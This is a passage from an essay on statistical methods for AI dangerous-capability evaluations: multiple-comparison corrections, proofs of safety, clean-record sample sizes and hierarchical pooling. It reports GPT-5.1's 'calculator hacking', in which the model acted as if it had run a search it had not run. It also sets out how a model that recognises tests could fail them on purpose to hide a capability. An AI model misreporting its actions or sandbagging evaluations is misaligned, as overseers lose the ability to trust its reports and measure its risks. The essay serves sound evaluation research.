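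He also pointed out that nine of the ten accuracy comparisons, five for experts and five for students, favored the people with GPT-4. The Bonferroni correction treats each p-value separately, so nine modest gains in the same direction count for no more than one. A test of each person's average score would combine the gains. For example, suppose GPT-4 improves scores on every task by 0.7 standard deviations, and scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5. A test of the averages would detect the improvement about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for an uncorrected test of one task.

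Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. When OpenAI counted how many experts scored at least 8 out of 10, the group with GPT-4 was ahead on all five tasks. Marcus compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the better biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to be ahead on every task. With a correlation of 0.5 between tasks, the chance of being ahead on all five by luck is 1 in 6.

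Marcus also singled out a task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, against one of the 25 without it, and described success as four times as likely with GPT-4. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.17. He chose this task because it stood out from the other four, and corrections are meant to guard against this kind of selection.

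His main objection doesn't depend on either of these arguments, and OpenAI had already accepted part of it. In the same document, the company observed that modern statistical methods are mostly designed to minimize false positives. It wrote that for evaluations of model risk, false negatives are "potentially much more costly than false ...". It asked for methods that capture risk more accurately but did not propose one.

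### When the single measure has to be chosen

Marcus's single test would have a false-alarm rate of 5% only if the analyst had been going to use that test whatever the data looked like. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, illustrate the problem with a trial that compared a cancer drug to a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for the Karnofsky index, a measure of how well a patient can function. A Bonferroni correction multiplies it by ten, giving 0.07, so nothing was significant. If the researchers had declared before the trial, even without a good reason, that they were mainly interested in the Karnofsky index, they would not have needed to adjust its p-value, and the result would have been significant.

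Pawitan and Sjölander then imagine a second research group that studies only the Karnofsky index and asks for that part of the data. This group runs one test and finds a significant effect. But if the first group had offered the data because the index had the best result, the second group's test would have been selected from ten.

Marcus is in roughly the position of the second group. He had a single question, but he knew from OpenAI's footnote that the answer was significant. OpenAI's write-up names no primary measure. An analyst could have tested accuracy or completeness, among the experts, the students or everyone together. If those six analyses were independent, a useless model would produce at least one significant result 26% of the time. They overlap a lot, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 5%. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that such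 choices can be a problem even for researchers who run just one analysis, because different data might have led them to run a different one.

Even so, accuracy was a more natural choice than the alternatives, because OpenAI listed it first and it was closest to the trial's purpose. OpenAI also suspected that completeness had risen partly because language models write long answers. The footnote is therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-4 made people more accurate, although the uncorrected p-value somewhat overstates the strength of that evidence. Marcus wanted a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test, which researchers specify and record before they see any results.

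Drug regulators have a similar rule. Guidance from the Australian medicines regulator, TGA (2024), gives an example in which multiplicity is not a concern because the researchers define the primary variables in advance and treat all the secondary ones as supportive. Planning the tests is not enough by itself. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, finds no scientific basis for the common advice that planned tests need no correction. An evaluator who plans forty tasks, any of which could count as a pass, still has forty chances of a false alarm. To avoid a correction, the evaluator would have to name one test that decides the result and use the others only to help interpret it.

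### How much power the correction cost

OpenAI doesn't state how many tests it corrected for. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants make 50 combinations. If it corrected for all 50, the significance threshold was 0.05/50 = 0.001, but it may have corrected for fewer.

Suppose that GPT-4 really does raise experts' accuracy on one task by 0.7 standard deviations, which is a fairly large effect. With 25 people in each arm, the expected difference is

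0.7 × √(25/2) ≈ 2.47 standard errors.

Under the normal approximation, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires a difference of at least 1.645 standard errors, and the observed difference will be that large about 80% of the time. The 0.001 level requires 3.09 standard errors, which is more than the expected difference, so power falls to about 27%. An exact calculation for the t-test gives 79% and 23%. By either calculation, the corrected test misses about three-quarters of real effects of this size.

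The loss would be smaller if OpenAI had corrected within smaller families, as the next table shows for the same effect.

| Tests in the family | Threshold | Power with 25 people per arm | People per arm needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 25 |
| 5 (one measure, one group) | 0.01 | 56% | 41 |
| 10 (one measure, both groups) | 0.005 | 46% | 48 |
| 50 (everything) | 0.001 | 27% | 63 |

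The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would recover some of the power, and more of it when more of the effects are real. If 25 of the 50 were real and all were this large, each would have roughly a 63% chance of detection. If only five were real, the chance would be about a third, which is hardly better than with Bonferroni.

Frane answers that researchers should limit misses by using a large enough sample rather than by tolerating more false positives. The GPT-4 trial would have needed about 250 participants instead of 100. For most studies, a larger sample is a question of money and time, but OpenAI also wanted to keep the trial small because every such trial creates a new group of people who know more about biological threats, and other developers' trials would add to their number. The company tried to expose as few people as it could without spoiling the study.

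When researchers can't get a large enough sample, Frane recommends that they make no claims until a more powerful study confirms the trend. Scientists can usually wait for that study, but a developer about to release a model has to act before it exists. If the developer releases the model on schedule, it has in practice treated the smaller study's result as a clearance.

### Putting a price on the two errors

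Whether the correction is worth the lost power depends on how many of the tested effects are real and how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose five of the 50 effects are real, each 0.7 standard deviations in size. Without a correction, the evaluator can expect to detect 4.0 of the five and raise 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 false alarms. With the correction, the evaluator can expect 1.3 detections and 0.05 false alarms. The correction removes 2.2 false alarms but adds 2.6 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 0.8 times as harmful as a false alarm.

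In general, if π is the share of tested effects that are real, the correction pays when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm < (1 − π)/π × (0.05 − 0.001)/(0.797 − 0.269).

The last fraction is about 0.093. If 1% of the effects are real, the break-even ratio is about 9, and if one in a thousand is real, it is about 93. A false alarm might cause a few weeks of delay and some unnecessary safeguards. A miss could contribute to a biological attack, but usually won't, because other tests may find the danger and few people would try to exploit it. Someone who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should reject this correction even if only 1% of the effects are real, but accept it if only one in a thousand is.

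We can use the same reasoning to choose the significance level directly. For a given share of real effects, and a given judgment of how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, the best level is the one that minimizes the expected total loss from errors. For this trial and an effect of 0.7 standard deviations, the best levels are as follows.

| Share of effects that are real | A miss costs the same as a false alarm | A miss costs 10 times as much | A miss costs 100 times as much |
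| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.11 |

The calculation doesn't use the number of tests, and it gives no special status to 0.05. If misses are very harmful, leaving the passes uncorrected at 0.05 is still too strict. The bottom left cell matches the Bonferroni threshold for 50 tests only by coincidence, since the correction would have given a different threshold if OpenAI had used three measures instead of five. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) calls the optimal significance level "elusive", because it depends on two numbers that nobody knows. In the table, it ranges from 0.001 to 0.40 as those numbers change.

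These calculations count the harm from errors on each of the 50 tests separately. Correction looks considerably better if a single alarm on any test is enough to hold back a model, because then it only matters whether the trial raises any alarm at all. If the tests are independent, a harmless model raises at least one alarm 92% of the time without a correction and 5% of the time with it. A dangerous model with five real effects raises an alarm almost always without a correction and 80% of the time with it. If 10% of models are dangerous in this way, correction is the better choice unless a miss is more than about 39 times as harmful as a false alarm.

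If the dangerous model has only one real effect, the corrected trial raises an alarm 30% of the time, and the break-even ratio falls to about 12. The uncorrected trial raises an alarm 98% of the time, but it would also do so 92% of the time for a model that gives no help at all, so a release committee could learn very little from the alarm. The case against correcting is therefore much stronger when evaluators investigate each pass separately than when any pass triggers the same response.

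### The older dispute among epidemiologists

Epidemiologists were debating whether to correct for multiple comparisons long before dangerous-capability evaluations existed. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, objected that corrections assume a "universal null hypothesis", under which chance is the default explanation for every observation. He thought this assumption undermined empirical science, which rests on the premise that nature follows regular laws. He also warned that scientists who are too afraid of false leads will miss important findings.

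Frane replies that a correction doesn't require assuming that the whole world is random. With only two true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one false positive can be nearly twice the nominal rate. Rothman's point has some force for leading AI models, because if they have most of the capabilities in a suite, there are few false alarms to prevent.

Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, made a broader attack, but one of his claims is wrong. He wrote that a significant result after a Bonferroni correction shows only that some difference exists among all those tested, not which one. Frane explains that the procedure limits false rejections even when some of the null hypotheses are false, so a researcher can draw a conclusion about each test.

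Perneger also thought it absurd that the meaning of a result should depend on how many other tests someone ran. In his example, a patient's abnormally low red cell count would become normal if the doctor had also ordered a platelet count. Frane calls this example nonsensical because nobody would apply a correction there, but the problem is realistic in an AI evaluation suite. If a developer adds ten tasks to a suite of forty and applies a Bonferroni correction, the cutoff for every original task falls from 0.00125 to 0.001, although the model hasn't changed. Perneger predicted that researchers would respond to routine corrections by publishing one p-value at a time, and a developer could similarly split a suite into several reports.

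His example of a miss is closer to the problem evaluators face. A high level of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, can indicate a heart attack. If a correction led doctors to dismiss the level as unremarkable, the patient would go untreated.

Still, Perneger accepts corrections in some situations, and a capability suite resembles several of them. One is when the question is whether the universal null hypothesis holds, meaning that every individual null hypothesis is true. For example, a researcher might test 40 immune-system markers from one family to verify that a disease is linked to none of them. Perneger compares this case to a healthy person having a battery of laboratory tests at a checkup. A committee that wants to know whether a model is harmless on all 40 tasks in a suite has the same problem.

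He also accepts that corrections are right for repeated decisions under a fixed rule. His example is a factory that tests a few light bulbs from each lot and rejects the lot if too many are defective. If the factory tested 20 bulbs from each lot and rejected the lot when any one was bad, it would throw away too many good lots. An institute that tests one model after another and blocks a release if the model passes any test does something similar. His article, which researchers often cite to defend uncorrected tests, therefore supports correction in a common use of an evaluation suite.

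Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, consider the advice never to adjust unwise when the effects under study are related, and hopeless for large searches. But they think the Bonferroni correction is right only if everyone with a stake in the result agrees that real effects are very rare and that a false positive is vastly worse than a miss. Those conditions are a little too strict for the GPT-4 example, because if 1% of effects are real, a threshold of 0.001 is the best choice even when the two errors are equally bad. But in a test of biological risk, few people would consider a false positive even as bad as a miss.

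Greenland (2021), in *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking*, adds that the choice of adjustment is so sensitive to the harm from each kind of error that people with different stakes will inevitably disagree about it. For ordinary research, Pawitan and Sjölander suggest that scientists worry more about missing a discovery, while the public dislikes being misled by false positives. The interests are probably different for dangerous capabilities, because a false alarm mostly hurts the developer, through delay and lost sales, while a missed danger mostly hurts the public. A developer that chooses a strict correction for its own model therefore gives more weight to its own losses, whether or not it means to.

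### How drug regulators handle side effects

Drug regulators worry most about false positives when a company claims that a drug works, but they usually worry more about misses when checking for side effects. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulatory affairs, quotes US guidance under which wrongly concluding that a drug is beneficial is "of primary concern". ICH E9, an international guideline on drug-trial statistics that the US regulator, the FDA, has adopted, accepts that adjusting for multiple tests is appropriate in safety data, but says that a miss, or Type II error, is "usually of more concern" there.

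The guideline suggests using p-values as a "flagging device" across many safety variables to pick out differences that deserve more attention. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, calls adjusting such flags "counterproductive". A pass in a dangerous-capability evaluation is much more like a sign of toxicity than proof that a drug works, so this advice is a strong precedent for leaving passes uncorrected at the first stage.

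Under ICH E9, researchers should report every indication of toxicity, look for other observations that support it, and take account of the number of comparisons when they judge whether the effect is real. Marcus's nine comparisons out of ten would count as supporting observations. If OpenAI had followed this approach, it would have flagged the gain in accuracy, reported the number of tests, and then run a new trial to find out whether the gain was real.

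Suppose the new trial again had 25 people per arm and used a threshold of 0.05. A comparison with no real effect would be significant in both trials only 0.25% of the time, while a real effect of 0.7 standard deviations would be significant in both 64% of the time. A single corrected trial would detect that effect only 27% of the time, but most of the increase from 27% to 64% comes from having twice as many participants. If OpenAI had recruited all of them at the start and corrected for 50 tests, the power would have been about 66%. Flagging first still warns the developer sooner, so it can add safeguards while the second trial is running.

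OpenAI would not have had long to run it, because the company released o1-preview in September 2024, eight months after publishing the GPT-4 study. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, OpenAI's tests had found o1-preview significantly more useful than Google for helping trained experts plan an attack, but had not found this for GPT-4o and older models. By June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biological weapons. These later models were more capable than GPT-4, so their results can't show whether the uplift from GPT-4 was real.

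## The case for correcting clearances instead of passes

The dispute over GPT-4 was about how much evidence OpenAI needed before calling the model dangerous, but OpenAI's published conclusion, that the uplift was mild at most, was closer to a clearance. On a third view, a developer that wants to call a model safe should have to show that it is. The null hypothesis is then that the model is dangerous. Wrongly rejecting it is a miss, or false clearance, so the significance level limits how often misses happen, and correcting for multiple tests makes the model harder to clear.

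### Proof of hazard and proof of safety

Toxicologists have the same choice. *Statistical evaluation of toxicological bioassays* (Hothorn, 2014) distinguishes a "proof of hazard", which starts by assuming that a substance is harmless, from a "proof of safety", which starts by assuming that it is harmful. Toxicologists almost always use the first approach, which Hothorn calls inadequate.

No finite test can show that a risk is exactly zero, so an evaluator who wants to prove safety has to decide how much risk is tolerable. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, advises researchers to declare this margin before they run the study and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within it.

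Suppose the experts' accuracy scores in the GPT-4 trial had a standard deviation of 2 points. The experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, so the 95% upper bound on the true gain would be about 1.8 points. If OpenAI had declared in advance that it could tolerate a gain of at most one point, it could not have cleared the model. Correcting for 50 tests would raise the upper bound to about 2.7 points. By contrast, the correction in OpenAI's own analysis made the reassuring conclusion easier to reach.

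### What zero successes can show

On an automated task, the margin is a success rate. Suppose an evaluator tolerates success rates below 5%, and a model fails all ten of its attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. The p-value is therefore about 0.60, which is almost no evidence that the model's success rate is below the limit.

The upper bound is the highest success rate that the record does not rule out. At 95% confidence, it is the value of p for which (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so

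p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

A Bonferroni correction for forty tasks lowers the significance level from 0.05 to 0.00125 and raises the upper bound on the model's success rate to 49%. After ten straight failures, the evaluator could not rule out that the model succeeds almost half the time.

Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 clean attempts, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Correcting for forty tasks raises that to 131. Evaluators who accept less confidence need fewer attempts. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of controllers for simulated robots, gives about 45 for 90% confidence.

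The tolerated rate also has to be well above the false-success rate. If a faulty grader scores 5% of a harmless model's attempts as successes, the model has only a 5% chance of producing the 59 clean attempts it needs to be cleared.

### Clearing the whole suite

The evaluator needs either 59 or 131 attempts per task, depending on the claim. In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980, published as a journal article in 1982), Berger describes a buyer of upholstery fabric that has to meet nine standards, including strength, colorfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each standard at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Berger proves that, without any correction, the buyer has at most a 5% chance of accepting a fabric that falls short of any standard.

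Suppose a model is dangerous on at least one of forty tasks, say a virology task. The evaluator clears the suite only if all forty tests clear the model, and the virology test wrongly clears it at most 5% of the time. The chance of wrongly clearing the whole suite is therefore at most 5%, whatever happens on the other 39 tasks and however the results depend on each other.

Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. The null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous on at least one task (a union), and the evaluator rejects it only if every task's test rejects (an intersection). *Hypothesis Testing*, a textbook chapter, contrasts this with the union–intersection test, in which a single rejection is enough. An evaluator who raises an alarm after any pass is using a union–intersection test and has forty chances of a false alarm. The evaluator may therefore need to correct for multiple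 tests when claiming that the model is dangerous on at least one task, but not when claiming that it is safe on all of them.

The worst case for the evaluator is a model that is right at the limit on one task and has no ability on the others. With 59 attempts per task, such a model is falsely cleared 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a model at the limit on two independent tasks. Broadly capable models are therefore falsely cleared much less than 5% of the time.

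Berger also notes that a realistic joint model of the nine fabric measurements would be very hard to build, since some are counts, some are continuous and some are probably correlated. Testing each one separately is easy. A suite that mixes hacking tasks, multiple-choice questions and uplift trials is likewise hard to model jointly but easy to test one evaluation at a time.

Drug regulators follow this rule when a drug has to work in more than one way. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. According to the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), requiring both effects creates no multiplicity problem but reduces the trial's power. If the drug has an 80% chance of succeeding on each of two independent measures, it has only a 64% chance of succeeding on both.

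Some statisticians have suggested making each test more lenient to compensate, but the FDA does not accept this. With two tasks, an evaluator might test each at the 22% level, since 0.22 × 0.22 is about 5%. A model at the limit on both tasks would be cleared about 5% of the time, but a model at the limit on just one could be cleared 22% of the time.

### Publishing a list of cleared tasks

A leading model will probably succeed at some tasks, so its developer can't clear the whole suite. The developer might instead publish a list of the tasks the model failed every time. Berger's argument doesn't cover a list chosen after seeing the results.

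Suppose a model is exactly at the 5% limit on all forty tasks, so that clearing it on any of them would be a mistake. If it makes 59 independent attempts at each task, it will have a clean record on 1.9 tasks on average, and it has an 86% chance of a clean record on at least one.

Requiring 131 clean attempts per task keeps the chance of any false clearance within 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding because it limits the expected share of false clearances on the list. With k clean tasks out of forty, its cutoff is k × 0.05/40, which gives these requirements:

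| Clean tasks on the list | Cutoff for each p-value | Clean attempts needed on each task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00125 | 131 |
| 10 | 0.0125 | 86 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 72 |
| 30 | 0.0375 | 65 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 59 |

When all forty tasks are clean, the requirement is the same as for the intersection–union test. Holm's procedure would be no easier to satisfy than Bonferroni's here, because tasks with equally long clean records have equal p-values, and the first one tested has to meet the full Bonferroni cutoff.

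Statisticians have already adapted the false discovery rate to equivalence tests. *Automatic Detection of Significant Areas for Functional Data with Directional Error Control* (2015) defines a version for comparing curves, based on the share of the region declared equivalent where the curves are not equivalent.

A false discovery rate of 5% still allows an average of one false clearance in a list of twenty. As with passes, that may be acceptable for screening, but it is hard to justify when one of the twenty concerns engineering a pathogen and the developer plans to remove a safeguard based on the list. In that case, the evaluator should run all 131 attempts.

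### The price of demanding a clean record

The opposite error is to hold back a model that is safe by the evaluator's own standard. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% on each of forty tasks, a fiftieth of the limit, makes 2,360 attempts at 59 per task. Its chance of failing every one is 0.999²³⁶⁰, or 9%. If the evaluator applies the unnecessary correction and requires 131 attempts per task, that chance falls to 0.5%.

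Much of this difficulty comes from requiring zero successes. An evaluator who makes 93 attempts per task and allows one success gets the same 5% upper bound, and the model's chance of clearing all forty tasks rises to 85%. With 124 attempts per task and up to two successes, it rises to 99%. This last option increases the total number of attempts from 2,360 to 4,960, which is feasible for most automated tasks but not for uplift trials. The evaluator has to choose the allowed number of successes in advance.

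Some evaluators will object to ignoring any success, since one genuine success shows that the model can do the task. They have a point if a single success is dangerous, as with designing a working weapon. A limit on the success rate makes more sense when each failure leaves the attacker worse off.

A limit of 5% is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. Someone who makes 59 independent attempts with a 5% chance each will succeed at least once 95% of the time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much assurance a clean record gives against repeated attempts at a task with several stages. In one example, a model fails all ten attempts at each of four stages, and the evaluator wants to be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%.

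The answer depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. Forty failures in all are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at each stage, if the rate is the same for all four. If each failure sends the attacker back to the start, as when defenders lock a hacker out completely, the attacker needs four successes in a row. Any given run of four attempts has a probability of about 0.00006 of succeeding, and 169 attempts contain 166 such runs, so the total chance is about 1%. If the attacker keeps all progress after a failure, any four successes are enough, and the chance of getting them within ten attempts is 0.8%. An eleventh attempt brings it above 1%. The same forty failures therefore support a risk limit of about 1% for 169 attempts in the first case, but for only ten in the second.

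### OpenAI's bound on new kinds of misbehavior

OpenAI has applied a correction for misses to real ChatGPT traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company previews a new model's behavior. It takes recent conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write one instead. It then uses automated graders to count known kinds of misbehavior and an audit to look for new ones. After release, the researchers repeat the measurements on real conversations.

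One of their hypotheses, in effect a clearance, was that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic after the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking. They tested it on roughly 700,000 sampled responses.

The bound assumes that the audit detects any new behavior that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds of behavior to find. Williams and colleagues divided an allowed error probability of 5% equally among the ten, leaving 0.5% for each. They then calculated that a behavior must average 20 occurrences per sample to have only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. In a sample of 700,000 responses, that is a rate of 0.00286%, or one response in 35,000.

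The audit found no new kind of misbehavior, as the hypothesis predicted. If both assumptions hold, OpenAI can be at least 95% confident that none was above the threshold.

The division by ten was stricter than this claim required. By Berger's argument, if some new behavior is above the threshold, the audit can wrongly report nothing only if it misses that behavior. Each kind could therefore have had the full 5% error budget, which would lower the required average from 20 occurrences to 15.7 and the threshold to 0.0022%. But dividing the budget gives a broader guarantee, because even if the audit had found one new behavior, the chance that it had missed another above the threshold would still have been at most 5%.

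The assumption of a perfect audit is much more doubtful. The main evidence for it is that the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. That is a single, fairly common behavior, and Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited. If the audit overlooks a fifth of the behaviors that occur ten times, the chance of missing any particular behavior is at least 20%, far above the 0.5% allotted to that behavior. A larger sample would help only if more examples made the behavior easier to notice.

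Sampling can't reliably detect very rare behaviors in any case. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts its method's limit at about one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company that may have a commercial interest in how developers test their models, but the main formula is simple enough to check easily.

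Suppose a model has either an unacceptable harm rate, p, or an acceptable one, r × p, where r is between 0 and 1. The chance of n harmless responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − rp)ⁿ in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by Λ. An evaluator who wants to cut the odds to a tenth needs Λ to be at most 0.1. Call this target τ. Taking logarithms gives n × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≤ ln τ. The logarithm on the left is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

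n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

The approximation works because ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small. With p at 1%, r at 0.5 and τ at 0.1, the exact formula gives 458 prompts and the approximation gives 461.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest shift in the odds that a single result can produce within a given budget. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is the most reassuring one possible, so the ceiling on evidence of safety is the shift it produces at the largest n the budget allows. Kaur gives 100,000 independent trials as an example of that limit. With r at 0.5, even a clean result on all of them can't halve the odds of danger if the unacceptable rate is below 0.0014%, or about one in 72,000.

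These are Kaur's sample sizes, all with zero harmful responses. The second row gives the number of prompts at which a model with the stated harm rate has less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful responses. It doesn't use the likelihood ratio.

| What the clean result achieves | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
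| Keeps the chance of a miss below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses these numbers partly to defend existing benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, is large enough to cut the odds to a tenth when the harm rate in question is 1%. It is much too small when the rate is 0.1%, because a model with that rate would produce no harmful responses on the whole set 59% of the time.

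The figures apply to one category of harm. An evaluator who tests forty categories and clears those with no harmful responses would need 666 prompts in each, instead of 299, to keep the chance of wrongly clearing any category below 5% when the harm rate is 1%. Related prompts raise the requirement further. If prompts come in families of ten and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 299 prompts carry about as much information as 157 independent ones.

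The number of prompts needed also depends on r. When r is 0.5, the evaluator has to distinguish two models that both cause harm, one half as often as the other. If the acceptable model never causes harm, cutting the odds to a tenth takes 230 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, about half of Kaur's figure. At a harm rate of 0.001%, it takes about 230,000, so Kaur's conclusion about rare harms still holds.

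The required shift depends on how bad each error is. If a miss is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the evaluator should clear the model once the odds of danger are 1/L or lower. With L at 100 and even starting odds, the evaluator needs to cut the odds to a hundredth, which takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1%. If the initial chance of danger is 10%, 478 prompts are enough. If it is 1%, two are enough, because the starting odds are already almost low enough. An optimistic developer can therefore justify releasing a model after hardly any testing, which is a good reason to have someone else choose the starting odds.

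Better sampling may ease the problem of rare harms. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations in which misbehavior is likely, then correcting for the bias. If an evaluator samples a risky kind of conversation a hundred times as often as it really occurs, each failure found there counts for a hundredth as much. This works only if the evaluator knows which kinds of conversation are likely to produce misbehavior.

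### What more attempts can't repair

All these bounds apply to the success rate under the conditions of the test. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts with the evaluator's prompts and tools, but on 30% with those of a skilled attacker, running more attempts will only measure the 1% more precisely. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have to assume that success rates in real use are no higher than in the test, and they point out that the test does not check this.

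Unrepresentative prompts cause the same problem. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

Even realistic prompts can give misleading results if the setup is slightly wrong. OpenAI's simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Sampling error can't explain a gap this large, because one or two cases in 100,000 responses would give an upper bound of only about 6 per 100,000.

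A model might also fail on purpose when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real conversations. Recognizing a test doesn't mean that a model will underperform on it, but a model that did could hide a dangerous capability. Suppose a model could succeed half the time but recognizes the test on 99% of attempts and deliberately fails those. It would fail 59 attempts in a row 74% of the time. Even with unlimited attempts, the evaluator would measure a success rate of 0.5% instead of 50%.

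Kaur recommends a positive control, in which evaluators run the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. Suppose an expert red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. Getting the same reduction from a benchmark with a harm rate of 0.1% would take about 4,400 prompts. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure cuts the odds by only a third. Kaur says developers often build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The control is also less informative about a model that hides its abilities, since the reference model may have been trying its best.

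## The case for one model of all the tasks

An evaluator who corrects either the passes or the clearances still produces a separate verdict on every task. Some statisticians think evaluators should estimate all the success rates together instead. Forty tasks run on one AI model all measure the same system, so the results on thirty-nine of them are evidence about the fortieth. These statisticians argue that joint estimates need little or no correction.

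Separate verdicts also turn small differences in score into large differences in conclusion. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a danger threshold at 25% correct answers. Few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% risky. The paper recommends basing decisions on probabilities instead of a single score.

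### Pulling noisy results toward the group

A hierarchical model is a statistical model with at least two levels. At the lower level, each task has its own success rate. At the upper level, all these rates come from one shared distribution, which the evaluator estimates from the results. If most tasks have low rates, a high score on one task is probably partly luck, so the hierarchical model lowers the estimate of that task's rate. Statisticians call this shrinkage, or partial pooling.

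Suppose an AI model makes 10 attempts at each of 40 tasks. It fails every attempt on 28 tasks. It succeeds once on seven tasks, twice on three, three times on one and four times on one. That makes 20 successes in 400 attempts, or 5%.

If every task had a true success rate of 5%, the number of successes per task would have a variance of about 10 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.475. The actual variance is 0.87, so some tasks are probably easier for the model than others. A beta distribution, which is a flexible curve for rates between 0 and 1, can describe this variation. It leads to a simple formula:

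estimated rate = (successes + w × m) / (attempts + w)

Here m is the average rate and w measures how similar the tasks are. The formula works as if the evaluator had seen w extra attempts at the task, with successes at the average rate. With m at 0.05, setting w to 10 reproduces the observed variance almost exactly. For a task with two successes in ten attempts, the estimate is

(2 + 10 × 0.05) / (10 + 10) = 12.5%,

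which is halfway between the task's own 20% and the group's 5%. A task with no successes moves up to 2.5%. If the evaluator had seen 20 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate would be 18.6%, because a longer record needs less help from the group.

Pooling also narrows the uncertainty. On its own, two successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. With pooling, the range is about 2% to 30%. If the evaluator considers a success rate above 25% dangerous, and treats every rate as equally likely beforehand, the task has a 46% chance of being above that line when judged alone. Taking the other tasks into account reduces the chance to 6%. (The pooled figures treat m and w as known. A full analysis would allow for the uncertainty in them too.)

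### Why pooling might replace correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, make the general argument, in a paper that a journal published in 2012. A Bonferroni correction leaves each estimate where it is and widens the interval around it. Partial pooling moves the estimates closer together, so fewer of the differences between them are significant. If each raw estimate has a standard error of s, and the true values have a standard deviation of t, pooling multiplies the z-score of a difference (its size in standard errors) by

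1 / √(1 + s²/t²).

When s is twice t, this factor is 0.45, so a raw difference has to be 4.4 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to count as significant. When the true values vary much more than the noise does, the factor is close to 1 and pooling changes little.

Gelman and colleagues ran simulations based on a study of SAT coaching in eight high schools, where the effect varied little from school to school. Separate analyses produced at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the simulations, compared with 5% for a hierarchical model. The direction of the significant differences was correct 63% of the time with separate analyses and 89% of the time with the hierarchical model.

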